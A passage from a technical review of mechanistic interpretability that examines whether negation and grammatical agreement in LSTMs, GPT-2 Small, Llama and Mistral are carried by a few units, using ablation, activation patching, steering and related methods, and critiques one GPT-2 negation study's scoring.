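| The boys near the cars … | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boys near the car … | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy … | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the car … | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars … | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |

Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. No other unit's removal consistently lowered accuracy on the harder sentences to about chance.

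Lakretz and colleagues also worked out how the two units work. Their cells hold the subject's number through the second noun, and their outgoing connections affect singular and plural verb forms in opposite ways. Another unit, 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb. Its connections push the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, which protects the stored value. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy alone, because it explains the drop.

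The researchers called the two units "grandmother cells". The label is a little generous by the strict definition, because their ablations tested only agreement, not other things the units might do. The choice of sentences also mattered. On a mixed set of sentences from a corpus, switching off the plural unit cut accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but switching off the singular unit had no similar effect. A search that used only those sentences would have missed the singular unit.

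Part of number agreement remained distributed. Ablating any single unit did little harm when the verb came soon after its subject, as in "The boys greet". To find out why, the researchers excluded the two number units and trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from all the others. It succeeded for several words but became consistently wrong around the second noun. The other units evidently encode the number of the latest noun, whatever its role in the sentence. So the network has a localist code for number over long distances and a more distributed one over short distances, and testing only one kind of sentence would have revealed only one of them. The same could easily happen with negation if every test sentence put "not" right before the word it negates.

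### More networks, and a second grammatical feature

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the search in 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked the units by how much switching off each one alone reduced accuracy, then switched off more and more of the top-ranked units together. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, accuracy fell to chance after two units were switched off on average, and after at most three in every network.

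Switching off still more units pushed accuracy below chance, meaning the networks now chose the singular verb most of the time. Singular seems to be the default, and the dedicated units mainly carry plural. If affirmation is a similar default, removing a negation unit should make a model answer as though "not" were absent, rather than guess. Experimenters should therefore report which wrong answers the model gives, as well as how many.

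Having so few number units limits what the network can do. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the network must keep track of "boy" and "farmer" at the same time. The researchers predicted that it would fail on the inner verb, "watches", because the number units would already be in use. On nested sentences like this, the network did score below chance on the inner verb. Italian speakers also found that verb harder, but they stayed above chance.

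The Italian networks also had to match adjectives to the gender of a noun, and their accuracy on this task fell close to chance after three ablations. *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models* (Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina, 2025) tested gender more thoroughly in eight French LSTMs, again with 1,300 units each. One test used "la robe avec le sac est bleue" ("the dress with the bag is blue"), where the adjective must be feminine to match "robe" although "sac" is masculine. In some constructions of this type, removing a single unit lowered accuracy by more than 40%. The same units mattered for past participles, as in "la robe est tombée" ("the dress fell"), so they are not specific to adjectives.

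The paper is inconsistent about how many units matter. The abstract gives one to five per model, the results section two or three, and the table one to three. All are tiny fractions of the 1,300 units. Removing the units harmed feminine agreement far more than masculine agreement, and Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that masculine is a default that the network encodes redundantly or diffusely.

None of these networks is a transformer. An LSTM has to store everything it needs from earlier words in one fixed set of cells, so a dedicated storage unit is useful. A transformer can use attention to retrieve information from the subject's position when it reaches the verb, so it may have less need for such a unit.

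The evidence from transformers so far is less dramatic. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) studied seven models with BLiMP, a benchmark that covers 67 grammatical phenomena with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of residual-stream coordinates whose activation size differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Setting these to zero lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for a random 1%. The average drop ranged from 0.76 points in the DeepSeek model to 20.91 in Gemma.

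In GPT2-XL, the smallest of the seven models, 1% of the coordinates is 768 units, far more than two. The researchers fixed the percentage in advance (they also tried 0.5% and 5%), so the study does not rule out a smaller core. Subject-verb, determiner-noun and pronoun agreement shared many of the units, and one unit in Gemma was in the top 1% for 52 of the 67 phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also acknowledge that other axes for the residual stream might reveal structure they missed.

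### How the causal tests work

All of these findings rest on ablation, one of several ways to intervene in a running model. A unit is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if changing that unit alone produces the behaviour. The examples below use a negated prompt whose correct answer is "solid" and a matched affirmative prompt whose correct answer is "gas". Let m be the score of "solid" minus the score of "gas". A high m on the negated prompt means the model has taken account of the negation.

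**Ablation.** The experimenter runs the model on the negated prompt, replaces the unit's activation with a fixed value and records how far m falls. The choice of value matters. Suppose a neuron has activation 5.0 on affirmative text and 5.4 on negated text. Setting it to zero removes the 0.4 that distinguishes the two, and also a constant 5.0 that later layers may depend on for other reasons. Setting it to 5.2, its mean over an even mix of the two, removes only the information about polarity. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score text, warns that zero ablation inherently pushes activations outside their normal range. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists random values and values from other inputs as other options.

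**Activation patching.** This method takes the replacement value from the other prompt:

1. Run the model on the negated prompt and save the unit's activation.
2. Run it on the affirmative prompt and record m.
3. Run the affirmative prompt again, but insert the saved activation.
4. Calculate how much of the difference between the two original runs the patch restores:

$$\text{patch score} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{affirmative}}}{m_{\text{negated}} - m_{\text{affirmative}}}.$$

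If m is 3 on the negated prompt, −1 on the affirmative one and 2 after the patch, the score is 0.75. This patch tests whether the unit is sufficient, while the reverse patch, which puts an affirmative activation into the negated run, tests whether it is necessary.

Corrupting components and restoring them can identify different parts of a circuit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a circuit in which one neuron combines the word "Peace" with information about "Nobel" from an attention head. Corrupting the head, the neuron or the word embeddings breaks the behaviour, so all of them are necessary. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings the behaviour back, but restoring the head or one embedding alone does not, because the neuron needs both inputs. If an experimenter restored only one component at a time, the neuron would appear to be the whole mechanism.

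Patching position by position also requires sentence pairs of equal length, such as "The door is not open" and "The door is now open". If the second sentence were "The door is open", patching would insert the activation for "not" at the position of "open".

**Attribution patching.** Patching 10,000 neurons in each of 30 layers, one at a time, takes 300,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates all of the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradient (the slope of m with respect to each activation):

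$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{negated}} - a_{\text{affirmative}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

The estimate is exact only if m changes in a straight line as the activation changes. Suppose a neuron contributes max(0, a − 1) to m, and its activation is 0 on the affirmative prompt and 3 on the negated one. The true effect is 2, but the estimate is 0 if it starts from the affirmative run, where the slope is 0, and 3 if it starts from the negated run, where the slope is 1. The formula needs both the gradient and the change in activation. In an informal experiment from a LessWrong forum discussion, *do we need sparsity afterall*, many neurons with a steep gradient barely changed between prompts, many that changed a lot had almost no gradient, and neither kind moved the model from one answer to the other.

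**Steering.** The experimenter picks a direction v, often the mean activation on negated text minus the mean on affirmative text, and adds a multiple of it while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

If an affirmative prompt now gets the negated answer, v is sufficient to change the answer, but this does not show that the model normally uses v. Near the final layer, for example, a vector that only promotes the word "solid" would produce the answer "solid" even if it had nothing to do with negation. A better test is to apply the same v to prompts with different correct answers. If v represents negation, it should shift the model towards "solid" when the correct answer is "gas", and away from "solid" when the correct answer is "solid". To test whether v is necessary, the experimenter instead removes the component of each activation that lies along v.

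**Distributed Alignment Search.** Ablation and patching require the experimenter to choose the units first. Distributed Alignment Search learns where to look instead. It starts from a hypothesis about a variable, such as "the model stores polarity separately from the topic". The experimenter runs the model on a base sentence, "The door is now open", and a source sentence, "The window is not clean". If the hypothesis is right, there should be a part of the activation that one can copy from the source to the base so that the model treats the door as not open, without starting to talk about windows. The intervention is

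$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + V V^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}),$$

where the k columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1. Together they span a subspace, and the formula exchanges only the part of the activation inside it. Training adjusts V over many sentence pairs until the output matches the hypothesis, while the model's own weights stay fixed. If k = 1 works, then one direction is enough to control polarity. The danger is that training can find a subspace that produces the right output but plays no part in the model's normal processing.

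| Method | What a positive result supports | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The unit is necessary | Equally many random units from the same layers; mean as well as zero ablation; unrelated tasks |
| Patching, affirmative into negated | The unit is necessary | Patches of unrelated units; prompts of equal length |
| Patching, negated into affirmative | The unit is sufficient, given the rest of the model | The same |
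| Attribution patching | Whatever the exact patch would test, but only approximately | Exact patches of the top candidates and of a random sample |
| Steering | The direction is sufficient | Random directions of equal length; normal strengths; prompts with different answers |
| Distributed Alignment Search | The subspace is sufficient to control the variable | New words and cues; random subspaces of equal size; the same search in an untrained model |

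All six rows also need held-out data, because the best of 10,000 neurons on one set of sentences will usually look worse on another. Kryvosheieva and colleagues chose their units using half of the sentence pairs for each phenomenon and measured the damage on the other half. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends combining methods and describes the evidence as strong when patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it and the effect carries over to new examples.

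### When removing a unit changes nothing

Suppose that two neurons, A and B, both have activation 1 on negated text and 0 on affirmative text, and that the model's tendency to give the negated answer is

$$m = \max(A, B).$$

On a negated prompt, m is 1. It stays at 1 if we switch off neuron A or neuron B alone, and drops to 0 only if we switch off both. Someone who tested one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that neither has anything to do with negation. Patching either neuron's activation from the negated run into an affirmative run avoids this mistake, because it raises m from 0 to 1.

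If the model needed both neurons, so that m = min(A, B), the results would be the opposite. Switching off either one would remove the whole ability, and restoring either one alone would have no effect. Experimenters can tell the two cases apart by running both kinds of test.

The LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied in 2019 had some redundancy. Removing any one unit left agreement over short distances almost intact. The researchers then found ten more units whose outgoing connections resembled those of the two number units, and removed all ten together. Accuracy fell significantly more than it did when they removed random sets of ten units, a test they ran with 1,000 sets.

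Testing every combination of units is impossible. A network with 1,300 units has 844,350 pairs and about 365 million triples. The Italian study instead ranked the units individually and then removed them in order, which works well when a few units account for most of the effect. But a perfectly redundant pair would rank last, because removing either unit alone has no effect. Finding such a pair requires other evidence, such as the connections that Lakretz and colleagues used or a patching test for sufficiency.

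### Indispensable without being selective

Ablation can also mislead in the opposite way, when removing units does harm the model but we misidentify the concept they handle. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, studied what they call Wasserstein neurons in transformer MLPs. A neuron's pre-activation is its value before the nonlinear function is applied. For most neurons these values roughly follow a bell curve, but for Wasserstein neurons they depart far from it. The name comes from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values of one distribution must move to turn it into another. These neurons also tend to produce very different values for very similar inputs.

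Much of the unusual structure lies below zero. A ReLU would erase it, but many current models use smooth functions such as the SiLU, which multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

A ReLU turns inputs of −1 and −4 into 0. A SiLU turns them into about −0.27 and −0.07, so the difference between them can still affect later layers.

To test whether models use this difference, Kong and colleagues set only the negative pre-activations to zero in the 1% of neurons per layer with the highest Wasserstein distance. One control did the same to a random 1%. The other targeted the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distance, adding more until text prediction in general had worsened about as much as in the main test. This took 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen. The table shows accuracy on BLiMP and on TSE, a second set of grammatical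 and ungrammatical sentence pairs. Random guessing would score 50% on both.

| Model | Test | Intact | 1% Wasserstein | Equal-damage control | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
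| | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

The equal-damage control is the most useful part of the design because almost any large amount of damage to a model will hurt its grammar. A comparison with 1% of random neurons would therefore not have shown that grammar was especially affected. In Llama, the control lowered scores on eight tests of reasoning and general knowledge by an average of about 11 points, compared with about 4 for the Wasserstein ablation. Kong and colleagues call this a double dissociation, meaning that each intervention mainly harms what the other spares.

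That conclusion holds less well for Qwen. The Wasserstein ablation lowered its score on ARC Challenge, a science test, by 5.4 points, compared with 2.7 for the control. That drop was nearly as large as the one on TSE (6.2 points) and larger than the one on BLiMP (1.9 points).

Even in Llama, the damage spread across many kinds of grammar, including subject-verb agreement, sentences with omitted words and, to a lesser degree, agreement between determiners and nouns. It was particularly bad for negative polarity items, words such as "ever" that need a negation or something like it nearby. "No student has ever left" is grammatical, but "Some student has ever left" is not. Intervening in the first four layers alone raised the error rate on sentences testing these words by 20%. The wider damage shows that the population as a whole is not specific to negation, although an experimenter who had tested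 only these sentences could easily have concluded that it was. A few neurons within the population could still be more specialised. One neuron in Pythia 1.4B, for instance, mainly separates "and" from other words.

These experiments also expose a weakness in searches for large positive activations. Many researchers begin with a list of the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, as the 2014 study of object detectors did with images. Suppose that a neuron has a pre-activation of −1 on affirmative words and −4 on negated ones. No ordinary example of either would appear on the list, although the neuron distinguishes them perfectly. Kong and colleagues found a similar case in a Pythia neuron, where both values were negative in eight of the ten word pairs it separated most. The sign of negative outputs also matters, since reversing it in the top 2% of Llama's Wasserstein neurons, while keeping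 the outputs' size, raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 6.50 to 2,277.

Using absolute values instead does not fully solve the problem. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ranked units by absolute activation, so a unit with +2 on one sentence type and −2 on the other would show no difference between them. Some of the Italian LSTMs had number units much like this, with positive values for plural and negative for singular. A search for negation should compare the full distributions of signed activations.

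### Measuring how widely an effect is spread

Each test produces a list of effects, one for each unit. "Localist" and "distributed" are the two ends of a scale, so it helps to calculate where the list falls. Let e₁, e₂, …, e_N be the effects of N units, sorted from largest to smallest.

The cumulative share is the part of the total effect that belongs to the top k units:

$$S_k = \frac{e_1 + \dots + e_k}{e_1 + \dots + e_N}.$$

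The participation ratio summarises the whole list in one number:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i e_i\right)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2}.$$

PR is 1 if one unit has all of the effect, and n if n units have equal effects and the rest have none. For cases in between, PR gives an effective number of units, as in these four examples.

| Effects | Share of the top unit | Units needed for 90% | PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
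| One of 6, four of 1 | 60% | 4 | 2.5 |
| Ten of 1 | 10% | 9 | 10 |
| One of 10, a thousand of 0.01 | 50% | 801 | 4.0 |

For the second row, the sum is 10 and the sum of squares is 36 + 4 = 40, so PR is 100/40, or 2.5. In the last row, the thousand small effects add almost nothing to the sum of squares, so PR is 4, which suggests a compact code. But half of the total effect lies outside the top unit, and it takes 801 units to account for 90% of the total. The same data can therefore look localist or distributed if a paper reports only one of these measures.

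Neither measure works well when some effects are negative, meaning that removing a unit improves the behaviour. With effects of 3, 3 and −2, the top two units account for 150% of the total, and PR is about 0.7, which makes no sense as a number of units. One can use absolute values, which give a PR of about 2.9, or report the units that help and the units that hinder separately.

Noise makes a code look more distributed than it is. If no unit in a layer has a real effect and the measurements follow a bell curve centered on zero, the PR of their absolute values is about 64% of the number of units, or about 6,400 for 10,000 neurons. A high PR is therefore convincing evidence of a distributed code only if the effects repeat on held-out sentences.

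Both formulas also assume that individual effects add up, but they don't in the examples with A and B. When the two neurons are redundant, each has an effect of 0, and neither measure is defined. When the model needs both, each has an effect of 1, and the sum is twice the model's actual ability. The remedy is to remove the top k units together and plot the remaining behaviour against k. The Italian study did this, so its estimate of about two units for plural agreement does not depend on adding up individual effects.

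## GPT-2 Small: the claim that a few attention heads carry negation

GPT-2 Small is an old and weak language model, but its small size (124 million parameters, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads) makes it convenient for testing individual heads. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) concluded that a handful of heads in layers 4 to 6 handle negation in this model, most notably L5H11 (head 11 of layer 5) and L4H4. They measured one part of negation, its effect on the next word.

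### How the researchers chose the heads

The researchers built 12,000 sentence pairs, each a statement and its negation, from eight templates about topics such as capital cities, jobs, colours and abilities. The negated sentences used seven cues: "not", "never", "no", "does not", "doesn't", "can't" and "cannot". The researchers measured the intact model on all eight templates but searched for heads using only the ability template, with contrasts such as "can jump" and "cannot jump". They balanced five of the cues at 268 pairs each, then used 938 of the resulting 1,340 pairs to select heads and kept the other 402 for testing.

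To select heads, they ran the model on the affirmative prefix (the sentence up to the word it had to predict), saved the attention output at the last token, and inserted it into the run on the negated prefix. This had the largest effect in layers 4 and 5. They then patched single heads in the most influential layers, ranked them by average effect, and set the top-ranked heads to zero on the test pairs.

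In the first of two controls, a null patch, which replaces an activation with an identical copy, changed nothing, so the patching code worked. In the second, ablating random heads had little effect. The second control is more informative. Together with the results on held-out test pairs, it suggests that the selected heads probably did not stand out by luck, though how to interpret their effect depends on the score used to measure it.

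### The Negation Effect Score

The Negation Effect Score (NES) compares the probability of one target token t after the affirmative prefix a and after the negated prefix n:

$$\text{NES} = \log P(t \mid a) - \log P(t \mid n).$$

The two sentences have the same target and differ only in the cue, so t is presumably the word that completes the affirmative statement, such as "France" for "Paris is the capital of". Suppose the model gives "France" a probability of 0.60 there. The table shows the score for several probabilities of "France" after "Paris is not the capital of".

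| Effect of "not" on the model | P("France") after "not" | NES | Verdict under the paper's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong shift away from "France" | 0.04 | 2.71 | failure |
| Moderate shift away | 0.08 | 2.01 | failure |
| No effect | 0.60 | 0 | no distinction |
| Shift towards "France" | 0.90 | −0.41 | success |

Al Mofael and colleagues count every score above zero as a failure because, they say, the model prefers the affirmative continuation. But when the target is the true completion, a model that responds to "not" should give it a higher probability after the affirmative prefix than after the negated one, which produces a score above zero. The rule would make sense for a false completion. If "Germany" had a probability of 0.01 after the affirmative prefix and 0.05 after the negated one, the score would be −1.61, and that would be a reasonable response to "not".

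The choice of sign reverses the meaning of the baseline results. On the capital-city template, the paper reports a mean score of 2.04 and a failure rate of 100%. That mean corresponds to the target typically being about 7.7 times less probable after the negated prefix, which is little evidence that the model overlooked the negation. The template about driving vehicles had the lowest failure rate, 24.57%, because negation usually made the target more probable there. For statements about what someone likes, neither sign is correct unless the text has already established the person's tastes.

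A positive score doesn't prove understanding either. Many more words can sensibly follow "Paris is not the capital of" than "Paris is the capital of", so the probability of any one word may fall for that reason alone. Scoring a false completion alongside the true one would help. If "France" fell much more than "Germany", the effect of the negation would depend on which completion is true. The paper concedes that its rule is strict and may count reasonable negated sentences from GPT-2 as failures.

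### What ablation and "rescue" changed

The interventions alter only the negated run. The first term of the score therefore stays fixed, and any change comes from the second:

$$\Delta\text{NES} = \log P_{\text{before}}(t \mid n) - \log P_{\text{after}}(t \mid n).$$

A rise in the score means that the target has become less probable after the negated prefix. The score rose for all five cues when the researchers ablated the selected heads on the ability template. They describe this result as weaker sensitivity to negation. But if the targets are true completions, the ablated model separated the affirmative and negated sentences more than the intact model did, which would mean that the heads had been weakening the effect of "cannot".

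The direction of the patching effect is also odd. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the output of a patched run usually lies between the outputs of the two original runs. Replacing the entire final vector of the negated run with its affirmative counterpart would make the two predictions identical and bring NES to exactly 0. The mean score on the ability template was 0.96, so affirmative activations should on average lower it, but patching the selected heads raised it. About 40% of the pairs started at or below zero, and for those a rise could be a move towards the affirmative run. Only results for individual pairs could show whether these pairs account for the increase.

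In the last step, a "rescue", the researchers put the heads' saved affirmative activations into the ablated model. They initially reasoned that this should bring the score back towards its baseline, but the score rose further. They then reinterpreted the test as showing that the heads are sufficient to reintroduce an affirmative bias.

This procedure could not have shown that negation was restored, because it never supplied any activations from a negated sentence. The affirmative activations overwrite the zeros at the same heads and the same position, so the model ends up in the same state as if those heads had been patched without being ablated first. The rescue is therefore the original patch applied to several heads at once. The researchers had picked those heads because patching them raised the score, so a further rise on the test pairs confirms that the selection also works on new examples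 of the same template. One could test whether the heads carry negation by inserting their activations from the negated sentence into the affirmative run and checking whether the model then continues "can" as though it were "cannot".

### Could the heads favour affirmative statements?

In their discussion, Al Mofael and colleagues suggest that the heads may instead carry a prior for factual, affirmative statements, so that ablating them removes a bias towards the usual completion and helps the model respond to the negation cue. This explains the ablation better than the paper's main claim does. It also reverses the scoring rule, since a rise in NES now counts as an improvement.

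*Copy Suppression* describes another head in the same model, L10H7, which lowers the probability of a token when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. This general function explains why earlier studies of particular tasks had found heads that systematically favoured the wrong answer. L5H11 and L4H4 might likewise have a function that is useful in most text but opposes negation in these templates.

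However, this explanation does not fit the rescue. If the heads promote the usual completion in affirmative sentences, inserting their affirmative outputs should make the target more probable and lower the score, but the score rose above even its ablated level. Taken at face value, the two results imply that the heads promote the target more after "cannot" than after "can". The heads evidently respond to some difference between the prefixes, which could be negation, the identity of the last token, or the number of tokens before it. Comparing "can" with other words that leave the sentence affirmative would help separate these possibilities.

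### The test on xNot360

The researchers also applied the interventions to xNot360, an existing set of sentence pairs, without selecting new heads. The mean score was 0.762 for the intact model, 0.755 after ablating eight heads and 0.764 after the rescue. Ablation lowered the score here, the opposite of its effect on the ability template.

The changes are also tiny. A drop of 0.007 means the target became about 0.7% more probable in relative terms, so a probability of 5% would become roughly 5.04%. After the rescue, the target was about 0.2% less probable than in the intact model. Even if an effect this small is real, it is weak evidence that a circuit found in one template controls negation elsewhere.

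The data is also a problem. Al Mofael and colleagues describe xNot360 as 360 naturally occurring pairs of affirmative and negated sentences. But Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues (2023), who created it, say in *A negation detection assessment of GPTs* that they built the pairs from templates and that only 180 of them negate each other. They were especially interested in conditionals. "If I study hard, I will pass the bar exam" and the same sentence with "not" in both halves can both be true, even though they may look like opposites. An average over all 360 pairs therefore mixes negations with non-negations.

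Nguyen and colleagues asked GPT-2 whether the second sentence of each pair negated the first. It scored 50% with 100% recall, which means it answered yes every time. In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues also found that GPT-2 Small performed nearly randomly on synthetic logic tasks, and they attribute its answers to which words are present rather than to logical structure. These results don't rule out a negation mechanism, since a model can fail such questions and still adjust its next word after "not", but they make GPT-2 Small a doubtful place to look for a general one.

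### Do other searches point to the same layers?

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, patched all 12 layers of the same model and got a different result. The 8,000 sentence pairs covered simple negation, sarcasm, intensifiers and other ways context changes sentiment. For simple negation, patching had its largest effect in layer 11, the last layer, and no phenomenon peaked in layers 4 to 7.

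Al Mofael and colleagues measured the probability of a word, whereas Hatua used a linear probe to read positive or negative sentiment from the final layer. Patching close to the probe changes its input most directly, which could by itself produce a late peak. The middle layers still accounted for 39% of the total effect in Hatua's results, compared with 46% for the last four. The two studies therefore disagree about where the effect is greatest, but neither shows that negation is confined to those layers. In two larger models, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B, *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) found that the most influential heads for identifying negation cues and their scope were spread from the middle to late layers.

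The GPT-2 head study found that, in sentences about ability, changing a few middle-layer heads at the end of the prefix alters the next-word prediction more than changing random heads does. The effect has the same direction for five cues. This is some evidence of localisation, but it doesn't establish that these heads carry negation.

### A localised circuit is not a localist code

If better experiments confirmed the original claim that these heads alone make GPT-2 Small respond correctly to "not", they would show a localised circuit, meaning that a small part of the network is enough to produce a behaviour. A localist code also requires each unit to stand for one concept and nothing else. A few heads could produce the whole effect of negation and still have other functions.

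GPT-2 Small has a well-studied localised circuit for completing a sentence with the right name. In a typical prompt, John and Mary go to a shop, John hands a drink to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary". *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) swaps the outputs of heads at the last token between prompts and measures how far the answer shifts. No single head scores above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, but a set of three scores above 0.9. Because the search covers every single head and pair, three is the minimum at that threshold. Al Mofael and colleagues call their own heads a minimal subcircuit, but ranking heads one at a time cannot establish this, because it could miss heads that matter only in combination. Even a proven minimum of three does not show what else those heads do.

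Most heads in this model appear to do several things. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the attention output of each layer. For each of the 144 heads, they inspected the ten features to which it contributed most. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, so about 90% seemed to have at least two unrelated roles. In one case they checked by ablation, L10H2 mattered more than any other head in layer 10 both for copying digits and for completing web addresses.

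Their list of notable heads includes neither L5H11 nor L4H4, so it offers no sign that either head is dedicated to negation. The closest match is L2H0, which they associate with short phrases after words such as "not", "never", "just" and "more". The absence of the two heads is weak evidence against the 2026 claim, because ten features give an incomplete picture of a head and the method misses functions that several heads share.

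An attention head can do several jobs more easily than a neuron can. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps track the width of a line of text. The same head also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. The paper explains that a neuron writes along only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its different meanings apart. A head writes along many directions, so later layers can read the output of each job separately.

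Each head has 64 dimensions, so the eight heads ablated on xNot360 can have up to 512 dimensions in total. Setting these heads to zero removes everything they contain, whether or not it concerns negation. Showing that a head is dedicated to negation would require evidence like that in *Copy Suppression*, which studied L10H7 across the model's whole training distribution and explained 76.9% of its impact with one function.

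An SAE feature may be a better candidate for a negation cell than a whole attention head. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features, lists one from layer 5's attention output labelled "negation or denial phrases". It is one of 49,152 features in that layer's dictionary, and another language model wrote the label, so it is only a lead. Removing that feature's direction while leaving the rest of the attention output intact would test for a negation cell much more directly than switching off L5H11.

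## Llama and Mistral: building a meaning for "not Y"

GPT-2 Small handles negation so poorly that it is hard to use for studying how a model gets negation right. In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Zhou and colleagues studied six newer models of about 7 billion parameters. They traced the mechanism in two of them, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, which have 32 layers each. The paper is mainly about how a model changes the meaning of a negated phrase and represents the result. The units they tested were whole attention blocks, a direction in the residual stream and some SAE features.

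### Suppression or construction

In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" each raise the score of "Italy", and the model can add the two effects. Adding effects doesn't work for negation, because "not" has to raise the score of "solid" when it negates "gas" and lower it when it negates "solid". A fixed contribution from "not" can't do both, so the model has to combine "not" with the word it negates.

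Zhou and colleagues consider two ways a model might process negation in prompts of the form "An X that is not Y is". Under the suppression hypothesis, the model promotes words for X and then suppresses those with property Y. For "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", it would promote both "dog" and "frog" and then suppress "frog". Under the construction hypothesis, the model first builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which then works together with "animal" to promote correct answers such as "dog".

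Earlier work on language models mostly favoured suppression, because researchers had found attention heads, such as L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, that lower the scores of the words they attend to. Some neuroscientists argue that people build a representation of the negated meaning.

Under the suppression hypothesis, the model could reuse its existing representation of Y with the sign reversed, so it would only have to add a marker for polarity. Construction requires a different representation of "not Y" for each Y.

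### Wrong answers from models that respond to "not"

The researchers wrote 81 questions by hand, used GPT-4 to expand them to 162, and put each into four templates, for 648 entries. The topics range from animals and planets to operating systems. Each entry pairs a negated prompt with an affirmative one that has "indeed" in place of the negation, and gives one correct answer for each. Call the affirmative answer y₊ ("frog") and the negated answer y₋ ("dog"). The basic measurement is how far the score of "dog" exceeds that of "frog":

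$$\Delta(P) = \text{score}_P(y_-) - \text{score}_P(y_+).$$

The model gets a negated prompt right if Δ is above zero. It counts as sensitive to negation if Δ is higher on the negated prompt than on the affirmative one, even if its answer is still wrong. For example, if Δ is −5 after "indeed" and −1 after "not", "frog" goes from about 148 times as probable as "dog" to 2.7 times as probable. The word "not" has a large effect, but the model still predicts "frog" for an animal that is not an amphibian.

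This combination was common. The first three columns of numbers in the table are for the intact models, and the last two are for the ablation described below.

| Model | Affirmative accuracy | Negated accuracy | Sensitivity | Negated accuracy, late attention disabled | Disabled from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 | 23 of 28 |
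| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 | 21 of 32 |

The models are probably not guessing, even though their accuracy is near 50% on a two-way choice, because their sensitivity is above 95%. The researchers also replaced the two answers with arbitrary words in 500 random versions of the data, and none produced as large an average shift as the real answers did. Results were similar when the researchers averaged over several correct answers per prompt, with accuracy on negated prompts between 52.8% and 64.2%.

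Sensitivity is a lenient measure, however, because it counts a tiny shift as much as a large one. The word "indeed" keeps the two prompts about the same length, which is good practice for patching, but it also emphasises Y. Part of the shift could therefore come from removing that emphasis. A third version with a neutral word would show how much "not" contributes by itself.

### Disabling late attention

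Zhou and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to "shortcut" heads in the middle-to-late layers. These heads promote "frog" when the prompt contains "amphibian", whether or not "amphibian" is negated. To test this, they needed to disable attention without damaging the rest of the model.

The method relies on a pattern in transformers called the attention sink. Heads that have no relevant information to move tend to put most of their attention on the first token of the text, usually a meaningless start marker. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) explains this as a way to avoid mixing too much information between tokens. In the negation data, the prompt's last token already put between 64% and 80% of its attention on the first token and itself, averaged over all heads and layers.

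"Sinking" a head means letting it attend only to the first token and the current token. If it originally had weights of 0.60 on the first token, 0.15 on the current token and 0.25 on everything between, blocking the rest and rescaling gives 0.80 and 0.20. The head can no longer bring in information from "amphibian" or "not", but its output stays closer to normal than if it were set to zero. The method isn't perfectly neutral, because it also increases the head's weight on the current token.

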